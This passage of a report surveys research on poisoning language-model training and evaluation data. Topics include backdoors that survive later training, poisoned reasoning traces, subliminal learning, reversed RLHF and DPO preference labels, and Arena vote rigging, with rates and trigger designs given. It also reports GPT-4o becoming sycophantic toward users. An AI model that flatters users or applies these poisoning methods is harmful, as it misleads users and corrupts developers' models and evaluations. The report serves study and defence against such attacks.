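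Training on pirate answers probably removed the backdoor because it changed how the model responds to everything, including triggered prompts. But when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and came back later in that training, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A developer who tested the model before the backdoor came back would have thought it was gone for good. The removal training also used unusually high learning rates and made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

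### Why the results disagree

The most obvious difference between these experiments is the amount of poison. Sanderson and colleagues planted their backdoor with 90 examples. The replication trained its Llama 70B models on about 470,000, half of which contained the trigger, and longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Several other teams mentioned in the same post used smaller models and less backdoor training, and their backdoors did not survive ordinary SFT. *Sleeper Agents* and its replication are therefore closer to the case of a developer or intruder who controls the training run than to that of a contributor who slips in a few dozen records.

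The effect of model size is much less clear. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, but they compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. In the replication, the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model.

Backdoor persistence shows no simple trend with model size in agents either. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave programming agents a backdoor that made them leak login credentials, then trained them on clean programming tasks. SFT reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on further tasks left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

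Their results suggest that the kind of later training is a more promising explanation. Zhan and colleagues rewarded their agents for fixing software bugs, but the reward did not discourage leaking credentials. Sanderson's preference data, like the backdoor, concerned harmful requests, and training on it removed the backdoor almost completely. Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 100 examples of the opposite behaviour greatly weakened a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5. Clean training on unrelated material can also work, but it took far more examples. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues put in Llama faded to nearly zero after 100,000 harmless examples.

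This explanation doesn't cover every case. In *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoor survived safety training that directly opposed the backdoored behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a broad study of agents with backdoors, also found that the effects of further fine-tuning ranged from erasing the backdoor completely to leaving it fully intact. An attacker can also prepare a backdoor for later training. When Zhan and colleagues modified the 7-billion-parameter model to make its backdoor last before handing it over, the success rate was 74% after clean SFT and 76% after reinforcement learning. However, this attack requires supplying the whole model, and someone who contributes only data can't adjust the weights in this way.

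The evidence suggests that later preference training tends to remove the effect of poisoned refusal examples if it is clean and covers similar requests. But many people who fine-tune open models stop after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so no later stage will remove the poison from their models.

### Poison in the reasoning

Each poisoned refusal in these experiments contains an answer that a careful reader would recognise as wrong. A training record for a reasoning model also includes a reasoning trace, in which a model works through the problem before giving its final answer. Traces often run to thousands of tokens, and few people read them.

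*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) took a public set of 1,000 reasoning examples and altered the reasoning traces of 10 chemistry problems to include favourable mentions of an invented textbook, leaving the questions and correct final answers unchanged. After training on this set, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model recommended the textbook in 79% of its answers about chemistry study materials and never mentioned it elsewhere.

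The attack also worked across subjects. With 10 chemistry traces in its training data that mentioned a commercial VPN service, the model recommended that service in 69% of answers about online privacy. The altered traces themselves discussed privacy, though the questions and answers did not, which helps explain the transfer. False beliefs were harder to plant than recommendations. The model adopted a misconception about chemistry in 43% of relevant answers and exaggerated the anonymity that VPNs provide in 22%. The attack worked best on code. When the researchers altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples, the model imported the wrong software library in 98% of the relevant programs, which would be dangerous if an attacker published malware under that library's name.

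The poisoned 14-billion-parameter models scored higher than the original model on three tests of mathematics and science, usually by 10 percentage points or more. Chaudhari and colleagues see this as an incentive for developers to adopt poisoned datasets. The improvement almost certainly comes from the sound 99% of the data, since scores stayed about the same when the researchers varied the amount of poison. The practical danger remains, because a developer who compares the model before and after training sees only an improvement.

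Later training did little to remove the planted behaviour. Three more rounds of training on a clean reasoning dataset reduced one model's success rate from 81% to 80%. Two rounds of DPO on mathematics problems reduced a smaller model's rate from 60% to 51%, but its score on a mathematics test fell by more than 12 points. None of this training involved study materials, so little in it would have changed what the models recommended.

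Filters also performed poorly. One that looked for improbable text caught 15% of the poisoned traces and discarded 18% of the clean ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rating each trace for consistency, caught only 18% of the better-hidden chemistry traces at a setting that discarded 14% of the clean ones. A person who knew which textbook to search for would have found all of them in seconds.

Chaudhari and colleagues did not try to weaken refusals, but such an attack matters because developers now include reasoning in safety data too, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Super. A reasoning trace with a polite argument for a bad principle and the right final answer might well pass a moderation classifier.

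### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it, so even someone who knew what the attacker wanted would have nothing to search for. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and have it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student becomes more likely to name owls as its favourite animal.

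The effect usually requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small change that gives the teacher its trait. This changes the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student with the same starting weights has the same *J*. If it takes one small training step of size *η* to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared distance, its weights move by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

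$$\langle \Delta,\; \eta J^{\top}J\Delta \rangle = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, and normally moves towards it, whatever the outputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the calculation shows that the effect is plausible but doesn't predict its size.

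*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general finding for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with somewhat larger effects for a few animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding to learned capabilities and backdoors, which matter more to an attacker than animal preferences.

Other follow-ups suggest that the effect is fragile. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), it weakens or vanishes when the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, differs between training and use. Developers and their customers often change system prompts. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined the role of the shared base model, using versions of the small Pythia model trained from different random seeds. The strength of the teacher's preference explained about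 74% of the variation in the student's when both came from the same version (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only 12% to 44% when they came from different versions.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a variant that is closer to safety data. The researchers use a model told to love owls to score pairs from existing preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and then train the student with DPO on the pairs they select. Nobody writes a new answer or changes a label. If someone used this method to plant a harmful trait, a reviewer who checked every record against its original source would find them all genuine, because the publisher would have manipulated the dataset only by leaving records out.

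For now, subliminal learning is a difficult attack for an outside contributor. In the standard experiment, the teacher writes all of the student's fine-tuning data, often 10,000 examples or more, rather than a small share such as 10 in every 1,000. The attacker also usually needs a teacher built on the same base model as the target. Olmo 3 doesn't meet this condition, because its safety responses came from DeepSeek R1, a model with a different origin. A developer that has a model write its own refusals, as the Index SLM team did, does meet it, but an attacker would first have to corrupt that model.

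## Corrupted preference labels from annotators and users

An annotator can corrupt preference data by picking the worse of two answers that a model has already written. This is easier than poisoning refusal data, which requires writing a bad answer whose faults a careful reader can see. The effect of each dishonest label depends on how many honest labels on similar prompts counteract it.

### Why a few reversed labels can be enough

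The opening section gave the score gap that a reward model learns when a share *q* of the labels is reversed. The formula comes from minimising the model's training loss. Suppose every record compares a refusal with a harmful answer, and the reward model scores the refusal *g* points higher. The average loss is

$$L(g) = -(1-q)\ln \sigma(g) - q\ln \sigma(-g)$$

Its slope is σ(*g*) − (1 − *q*), which is zero when σ(*g*) = 1 − *q*, or

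$$g = \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

At *q* = 5% the refusal keeps its lead of 2.9 points.

Honest annotators also disagree with each other, which makes random reversals matter even less. If 20% of honest labels favour the harmful answer, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. An attacker who reverses a random 5% of all labels raises that 20% to 23%, which reduces the gap only to 1.2.

If the attacker adds a trigger to their prompts, the gap is *g* on ordinary prompts and *g* + *t* on prompts that contain the trigger, where *t* is whatever the reward model learns about the trigger. Only the attacker's records contain it, and all of them favour the harmful answer. Each one pushes *t* down with a strength of σ(*g* + *t*), and no honest record pushes it back up. With enough training, *g* + *t* would become negative however small the attacker's share of the dataset was. The poison rate affects only how quickly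 this happens, which still matters because developers usually stop after one or two passes through the data.

If the trigger appears in *h* honest records and *a* attacker records, the best-fitting gap on those prompts is ln(*h*/*a*). The attacker then has to outnumber the honest people who use the same words, as in Hardt and colleagues' résumé example.

### Poisoning the reward model is the easy part

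Rando and Tramèr tested a triggered attack on Anthropic's public preference data, using the part in which workers had picked the less harmful of two answers. Their imagined attacker is an annotator who adds a secret trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They simulated this by adding a trigger to existing prompts and swapping which answer was labeled better, then trained reward models based on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

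The table shows how often the reward models agreed with the original human choice on about 2,200 test pairs.

| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

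At a poisoning rate of 0.5% (212 conversations), accuracy on triggered prompts averaged about 44% across the two sizes, so the models already favoured the harmful answer more often than not. Accuracy levels off near 27% because the clean 7B model agrees with people about 73% of the time, and a model that reversed all of its judgements would agree 27% of the time. At a rate of 5% the reversal is nearly complete, and more poison can only make the model more confident in its reversed judgements. Accuracy without the trigger didn't fall, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary data would not have noticed the poisoning.

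The attacker did not need to choose the conversations or the trigger carefully. Poisoning the most harmful conversations, or only those on one topic, worked about as well as poisoning random ones. All seven triggers that Rando and Tramèr tried were effective, including one only a single token long.

They then used the poisoned 7B reward models to train chat models with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described in the opening section. After one pass of PPO, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the conversations (about 2,100) were poisoned, ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model. The threshold was the same for chat models of both sizes. The backdoor also worked for harmful topics that the poisoned prompts had not covered.

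### Why the backdoor often fails to reach the chat model

Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it has to tolerate much disagreement between annotators. That may be part of the explanation, but the reward model also learned from those noisy labels, and 212 conversations were enough to reverse it. The main obstacle to poisoning seems to come later, when the chat model learns from the reward model's scores.

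PPO trains the chat model on its own answers, so a high score for harmful answers has no effect until the model writes one. The theoretical optimum of this process makes the dependence clear. If *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, the ideal final model satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *r* is the reward model's score. The reward multiplies an answer's existing probability, so an answer that the SFT model almost never gives needs a very large score advantage to become common.

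Real training is further from this optimum when harmful answers are rare, because the model learns only from the answers it samples. Suppose the SFT model complies with one triggered request in 500, and PPO samples one answer per prompt. At a poison rate of 0.5%, a single pass includes 212 triggered prompts, and the model most likely never complies, so the reward model has nothing harmful to reward. At 5%, there are about 2,100 triggered prompts, and the model would comply about four times on average. Each of those answers earns a high score, which makes the next one more likely. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a tenfold increase in poison can take an attack from no effect to a strong one.

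The experiments fit this account. With two passes of PPO, the attack worked at a 3% poisoning rate, although the backdoor was weaker than with one pass at 5%. Poisoning only conversations about murder also worked at 3%, but that backdoor was mostly limited to the topic of murder.

Rando and Tramèr conclude from the two-pass result that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model is trained on. Two passes at 3% include more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, but half of them are repeats. The dataset was also the same size throughout, so the experiment can't show whether an attacker would need more poisoned records in a larger one. This matters because Souly and colleagues found that the number needed for pretraining and SFT barely changed as the clean data grew.

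It is also unclear how much of the backdoor came from the preference labels. In the main experiments, the SFT data also contained the poisoned conversations. Rando and Tramèr say in a footnote that the attack works without this, but Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect after clean SFT.

The attack also depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts for PPO. Anthropic did this when it created the dataset, but a developer who used new prompts would never show the model the trigger during this stage. Supplying 5% of the labels would take only one dishonest person among 20 annotators who each do an equal amount of work, but in a workforce of 1,000 it would take 50 people who all use the same trigger.

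### Attackers with more or less control

Rando and Tramèr's attacker writes prompts and chooses between answers. Other researchers have studied attackers who can do less than this, or considerably more.

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the most restricted attack, RankPoison, which only reverses labels. It is meant to make a model write longer answers, which cost more because companies often charge by the token. The attacker searches the whole dataset for pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred, and selects those in which the two answers were about equally safe. Reversing these labels teaches the reward model to favour length without teaching it much about harm.

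Wang and colleagues reversed a selected 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73.1% of test prompts, and its answers averaged 86 tokens, compared with 63 for the clean model. When they instead reversed the same number of labels at random, among pairs where the longer answer had lost, the model gave longer answers on only 57.1% of prompts. The random reversals were also easier to notice because they raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, while the selected reversals raised it to 9.9%.

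RankPoison is hard to spot in individual records because a reviewer could defend almost every reversed label as a matter of taste. However, it is less realistic as an attack by one annotator, who sees only their assigned pairs and can't search the other 300,000. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their study as a worst case.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker much more control. Their attacker publishes or contributes complete preference pairs, including the answers, to make the model mention a company or a group of people in a favourable or unfavourable light. In a typical poisoned pair, the preferred answer contains the desired mention, and the rejected answer is either an ordinary one or one that expresses the opposite opinion. The attack uses no trigger, so it succeeds if the model mentions the company or group in reply to ordinary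 prompts.

They added 3,500 pairs (1%) to a dataset of 349,000 taken from Reddit, and 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to 44,000 from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. They also added the preferred answers to the SFT data. They used best-of-N instead of PPO. In this method, the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains on the chosen answers. They repeated this three times.

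The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of subject, opinion and dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the desired mention became more frequent over the three rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the top-scored answers. In ten combinations, all with favourable mentions, it appeared in at least 95%. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant, and five of those attempts ended at 3% or less.

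Best-of-N amplifies rare behaviour. If a model mentions a company in 2% of its answers, the chance that at least one of 32 answers mentions it is 1 − 0.98³², or 48%. A reward model that strongly favours the mention can therefore raise it from 2% to nearly half of the training examples in one round. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded if the SFT model mentioned the subject in more than 5.3% of its answers, the rate at which this chance reaches about 82%. A clean reward model rarely picked the poisoned model's answers with the mention until most of the answers contained it. They recommend taking SFT data and reward-model data from different sources, so that one contributor is less likely to corrupt both.

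*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO. The attacker can edit or swap answers and add a trigger to the prompt, but does not change the SFT data. In one group of tests, another model rewrote the preferred answers to mention a company, a politician or a political issue, and the poisoned records made up 3% of the Anthropic data.

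The same poisoned data affected some models much more than others. Averaged over four subjects, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 81.9 percentage points in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model and by 0.7 points in the 9-billion-parameter Yi 1.5 model. Larger Qwen 2.5 models were generally more vulnerable than smaller ones, but the larger Yi model was slightly less vulnerable than the smaller one. A developer therefore can't assume that a poisoning rate that was harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

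Fu and colleagues also found evidence that honest records containing the trigger weaken the attack. Their standard trigger was an ordinary question that could end almost any message. It led an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to mention the chosen company in 5.6% more of its answers, but with two triggers that made no sense in context, the increase was over 90 points. Triggers can also work with values that the attacker never put in the poisoned data. When the poisoned prompts gave the year as 2024 or 2025 and clean prompts gave 2022 or 2023, the poisoned models also became unhelpful for 2026 and 2027.

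| Source | What the attacker controls | Poison rate | Training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | 5% | PPO | Harmful answers to triggered prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels only, chosen from the whole dataset | 5% | PPO | Longer answers on 73.1% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole records, and some SFT data | 1% or 4.6% | Best-of-N | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded |
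| Fu and colleagues | Prompts, answers and labels | 3% | DPO | 0.7 to 81.9 points more mentions, depending on the model |

The similar rates in the table don't mean the attacks were equally difficult, because making a model wordier is a much smaller change than making it help with a crime. Baumgärtner and colleagues' 1% is also more records than Rando and Tramèr's 5%, because it comes from a very large dataset.

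### Is DPO more exposed?

DPO trains directly on the answers in the records, which ought to make it easier to poison than PPO.

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data could be enough, using the same Anthropic dataset as Rando and Tramèr. This figure applies to an attacker who first trains a copy of the developer's model with DPO on the clean data, then finds the pairs on which that copy most strongly favours the honest answer, adds a trigger to their prompts and swaps the answers. These pairs are the clearest examples of good behaviour in the dataset, so reversing them contradicts what the model would otherwise have learned most firmly.

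When these selected records made up 0.5% of the data, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained for five passes gave triggered answers that GPT-4 rated 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness. Poisoning records at random gave a rating of 3.43 at 4% of the data and 2.26 at 0.5%. After two passes, the rating with the selected records was only 2.09.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such difference between DPO and PPO when the attacker chose records at random, as both methods required poisoning about 4–5% of the records. The most influential records also varied by model. Llama 2's hardly overlapped with those of Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of theirs with each other. An ordinary annotator would have neither the complete dataset nor a copy of the model to be trained. The attack was far harder without a trigger, and even poisoning a carefully selected 25% of records only matched the effect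 of poisoning 50% at random.

A theoretical analysis points the other way, at least for some attacks. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many preference pairs an attacker must add to make a model behave in a chosen way. If *D̄* is the clean dataset, *D* is the attacker's addition and *π*† is the behaviour the attacker wants, the problem is

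$$\min_{D} |D| \quad\text{such that}\quad \big\|\pi^{\dagger} - \pi(\bar{D}\cup D)\big\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

The attacker looks for the smallest addition that brings the trained model within a distance *ε* of the target. Nika and colleagues derived upper and lower limits on the size of this addition for RLHF and DPO. They conclude that the further the target is from the model's starting behaviour, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near that behaviour compared with RLHF.

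The analysis makes the strong assumptions that rewards are linear functions of an answer's features, and that the attacker knows everything about the training process and can find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. More importantly, it assumes that RLHF always finds the best possible behaviour for the learned reward. Real PPO often doesn't, because the model may never generate the answer that the attacker wants to reward. This limited exploration seems to be RLHF's main protection in practice, and the theory leaves it out.

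Another experiment, in an appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), found that poisoning worked poorly through DPO. The paper mainly studied poisoned benchmark and training data under SFT, where its attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. In the DPO experiment, 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned. Their preferred answers expressed a negative opinion of AI whenever AI was the topic, and their rejected answers gave similar information without the opinion. On new prompts about AI, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model expressed the negative opinion 30% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 7% of the time, up from 1% for both.

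The models had learned the labels almost perfectly, assigning a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the rejected one in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs. Wu and colleagues' suggested explanation is that DPO optimises the relative probability of the two answers. Suppose the attacker's answer has a probability of one in a million and the rejected one a probability of one in a thousand. DPO can reverse their order by making the rejected answer ten thousand times less likely. The model now ranks the attacker's answer higher but is no more likely to write it than before.

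This helps explain why the DPO results differ so much. Most models can already comply with a harmful request, and refusal is the only obvious alternative, so making refusal less likely makes compliance more likely. Sanderson and colleagues' DPO experiments tested this case, and the attack worked well. If a model has many acceptable ways to discuss AI, making one neutral answer less likely mostly makes other neutral answers more likely. The experiments also differ in the base model, the trigger and the number of passes through the data, and Fu and colleagues' results show that the base model alone can determine whether an attack succeeds.

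DPO appears more vulnerable than PPO to backdoors that weaken refusals. The most direct evidence is Sanderson and colleagues' comparison, in which corrupt preference data alone was enough under DPO but had to be combined with poisoned SFT data under PPO. The 0.5% figure shows what a very well-informed attacker could do and should not be used as a general threshold. An attacker may not need to change the text or labels, since Jian and Yang poisoned DPO by altering only the images.

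### Reward models that learn to prefer bad advice

Many developers download a reward model and adapt it. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, published in October 2026, Puri and Prakash examined what happens if the data for this adaptation is bad. They used two open reward models with 8 billion parameters, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 preference pairs from a single field, either medicine or finance. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice, with the harmful answer marked as better.

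The reward models learned a much broader preference than the one in the data. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer in the test pairs. Afterwards, it preferred harmful answers without any trigger. It did so in 86.0% of pairs from the seven other fields, which included law, careers and home safety, after training on medicine, and in 97.3% after training on finance.

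The effect was weaker on questions that didn't ask for practical advice. On test pairs built from eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the preference for harm was 16.9% after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. The models seem to have learned to favour bad advice that sounds reasonable rather than harm in general.

A standard test would not necessarily reveal the corruption. On RewardBench 2, a common benchmark for reward models, the two fine-tuned Llama-based models lost about 5 points overall and between 6.6 and 11 points on the safety section. They still scored higher overall than the original Qwen-based model, so a developer choosing among the three by overall score would have picked a corrupted one.

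Puri and Prakash also looked at how the preference reversed inside the model. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, and compares it with a fixed direction, *w*. The score is

$$r = w^{\top}h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\alpha$$

where *α* is the angle between the two. Fine-tuning first made the lists for sound and harmful answers much more alike, reducing the angle between them from 27.6° to 3.5° in the Llama-based model. A shift of little more than one degree was then enough to put the harmful answers ahead.

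Fine-tuning on harmless data also moved representations of sound and harmful advice close together. Puri and Prakash saw this in a comparison model that they trained to prefer the more polite of two sound medical answers. It preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of the test pairs, but the original model never did. Their results suggest that any narrow fine-tuning might make a reward model easier to poison, though they didn't test this by poisoning a model already fine-tuned on harmless data.

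Reward models were more vulnerable to this data than the language models they were built from. When the researchers trained a Llama language model on the same 1,000 pairs with DPO, it assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer in about 70% of test pairs, up from 25%. But none of the 800 replies it wrote were misaligned. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, the model's preferences between answers changed a lot, but what it wrote changed little or not at all.

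All 1,000 pairs in the fine-tuning data were reversed, so these results don't apply to an annotator who slips a few bad labels into a large dataset. They are closer to the case of a developer who adapts a reward model with one untrustworthy dataset, or downloads a reward model that somebody else has corrupted. Puri and Prakash did not train a chat model with their corrupted reward models, so it is unknown whether the preference would carry over. It might not, since PPO often failed to pass on the backdoors described above. However, a reward model that favours bad advice on every prompt would have many more opportunities to influence the chat model than one that responds only to a rare trigger.

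### What ordinary users can do with ratings

Ordinary chatbot users supply only prompts and ratings, while the model writes the answers, so it might seem that users could only reinforce what the model already says.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that this protection is weaker than it looks, because a prompt can strongly influence what the model says. A user can write a prompt that makes the model sometimes give a true statement and sometimes a false one, then rate the false statements up and the true ones down. If the developer trains on these ratings, the model may become more likely to make the false claim even when nobody prompts it to.

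The attack works best when both statements are about equally likely. Let *p* be the chance that the model makes the false statement. The user can rate that statement up only when it appears, and in a simplified case with two possible answers, each such rating has an effect proportional to 1 − *p*. The average effect is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 50% and zero when the model always or never makes the claim. Hillel and colleagues found such mixed responses in practice, with GPT-5 producing the false statement in 43% of attempts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 47%, and Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, in 68%.

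They then simulated a developer that trains on user feedback. Their dataset had 2,000 examples, 10% from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preference data. Most of the training used KTO, which is related to DPO but learns from single answers rated good or bad. The results below are for Zephyr.

In one attack, the trained model chose a false description of an invented animal over a statement that the animal doesn't exist 51% of the time, up from 5%. This rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. With false financial news, the model chose the false answer 80.7% of the time, up from 34%. In a separate experiment, the researchers put false answers directly into the training data, and the model then chose the false answer 97% of the time and gave it in 93% of written answers. Those rates are an upper bound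 for someone with access to the data, and attacks made only through user ratings didn't come close to the rate for written answers.

The model rarely made false claims when it had to answer in its own words. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples and as much as 40% poison, it reverted to what it had known before. False claims appeared only when half of a 10,000-example dataset was poisoned, and then in 16% of answers. So it took far fewer poisoned ratings to change which of two statements the model picked than to change what it said in its own words.

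The exception was code, where Hillel and colleagues used ratings to favour programs that skip a standard security check on internet connections. At the original 10% poison rate, the model left out the check in 60% of the programs it wrote. They suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it believe something new. This is worrying for safety behaviour, because most models can also comply with requests they normally refuse. Nobody has yet tested whether ratings alone could weaken refusals.

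The effect was smaller with DPO. At the same poison rate, the trained model chose the false description of the animal in 11% of cases and gave it in 5% of written answers. KTO and DPO use the same ratings differently, so the KTO figures may not apply to every developer that trains models on user feedback.

A large company collects far more than 2,000 ratings, but the additional honest ratings may not cancel out one attacker's. In the financial news experiment, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones. The clean examples were about other subjects, so they did little to contradict the attacker, for the same reason that unrelated web pages don't weaken a backdoor. The researchers did not test larger datasets. They also used simulated logs instead of a live service, where a developer might discard most ratings or limit how many it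 takes from each account.

### When honest ratings mislead

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Hillel and colleagues cite the episode to illustrate the risks of learning from user feedback. OpenAI explained that the update had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

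This is the clearest evidence that user ratings can help make a widely used model worse, though no attacker was involved. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. It also doesn't show that a small group could have caused the change, since the ratings came from a very large number of people.

Honest ratings can do this because the formula for the score gap treats a reversed label the same way whether the rater lied or preferred the worse answer. If 60% of users prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, a reward model trained on their choices will score flattery about 0.4 points higher. More ratings from the same users only make that estimate more precise, because a large dataset averages out random mistakes but not a preference that most users share.

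OpenAI had also tested the update on a small group of users before its full release, and the results looked good. Those users seem to have liked the new model for much the same reason it had earned high ratings in training.

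## Corrupted evaluation data: votes, test sets and graders

OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o after tests that no one had tampered with gave a misleading result. Someone who corrupts evaluation data could cause the same kind of mistake on purpose. This wouldn't change the model itself, but a false score can change which version a developer releases or a customer buys, and how much people trust the model.

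Some people also bet on the scores. DeFi Rate, a site that promotes prediction markets, explains that "best AI model" contracts on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket depend on which model ranks first on Arena's text leaderboard. (Arena is the current name of LMArena, the voting site described in the opening section.)

Evaluation data often becomes training data later. Arena's published rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allow it to share conversations from tests of unreleased models with the companies that made them, to help improve those models. NVIDIA has also used Arena votes to train a reward model. The same false vote could therefore mislead customers and later distort a model's training.

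### How a vote on two models moves a third

Arena hides the names of the two models until the visitor has voted. It ranks all its models with the Bradley-Terry formula used for reward models, but gives each model a single score instead of scoring every answer. It fits all the scores together, so a vote on one pair can affect every model in the ranking.

Suppose three models have each met the others 100 times.

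| Match | Honest votes | After two false votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A against C | 75–25 | 75–25 |
| B against C | 76–24 | 76–26 |

A and B are tied head to head, so their order depends on how they did against C. B ranks first at the start because it beat C slightly more often. Then somebody casts two false votes for C over B, which lowers B's win rate against C to 74.5%, below A's 75%. A moves into first place without any new votes on A.

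Surprising votes have the largest effect. When B has a 95% chance of beating C, one loss to C cancels the effect of 19 wins. Similarly, one poisoned refusal example can outweigh many clean ones in SFT.

### How many false votes it takes

An attacker first has to work out which anonymous model wrote which answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, did this with a simple classifier based on word counts. It identified a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tried.

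They then simulated an attack on a copy of Arena's historical record of about 1.7 million votes. It took 696 false votes to move the second-placed model into first, and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there. Models at the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move, so the last-placed model could climb four places with 381 false votes.

The attacker's chosen model appeared in about 1.5% of battles, so casting those 696 votes meant asking 45,000 questions and usually leaving without voting. With no defences in place, the main cost would still have been only about $440, for building the classifier.

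Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, avoided most of this waste by voting on every pair, using the effect in the three-model example. With 20,000 false votes, a little over 1% of the total, they raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with about four when they voted only on battles that included the chosen model. In one test, a model in 92nd place rose five or six places even though it appeared in none of the new battles.

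Min and colleagues also say that hundreds of false votes can be enough to improve a ranking. That is plausible for a model just behind its nearest rival, but their main results come from simulations with 20,000 votes. They count every battle as a vote, so that figure is comparable to the 45,000 questions in the other study, not to the 696 votes.

Neither team cast false votes on the live site. In a note in the January 2025 paper, Arena's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. An anonymous person has claimed online to have rigged votes to win bets on the ranking, but this is unconfirmed.

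### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can also depend on very few votes when nobody is cheating. Huang, Shen and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025). Removing two votes (0.003%) from a public collection of 57,477 old Arena votes was enough.

In the two votes, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The formula gives the most weight to surprising results like these. Without the two votes, the second-placed model overtook the first-placed one, which was also a version of GPT-4.

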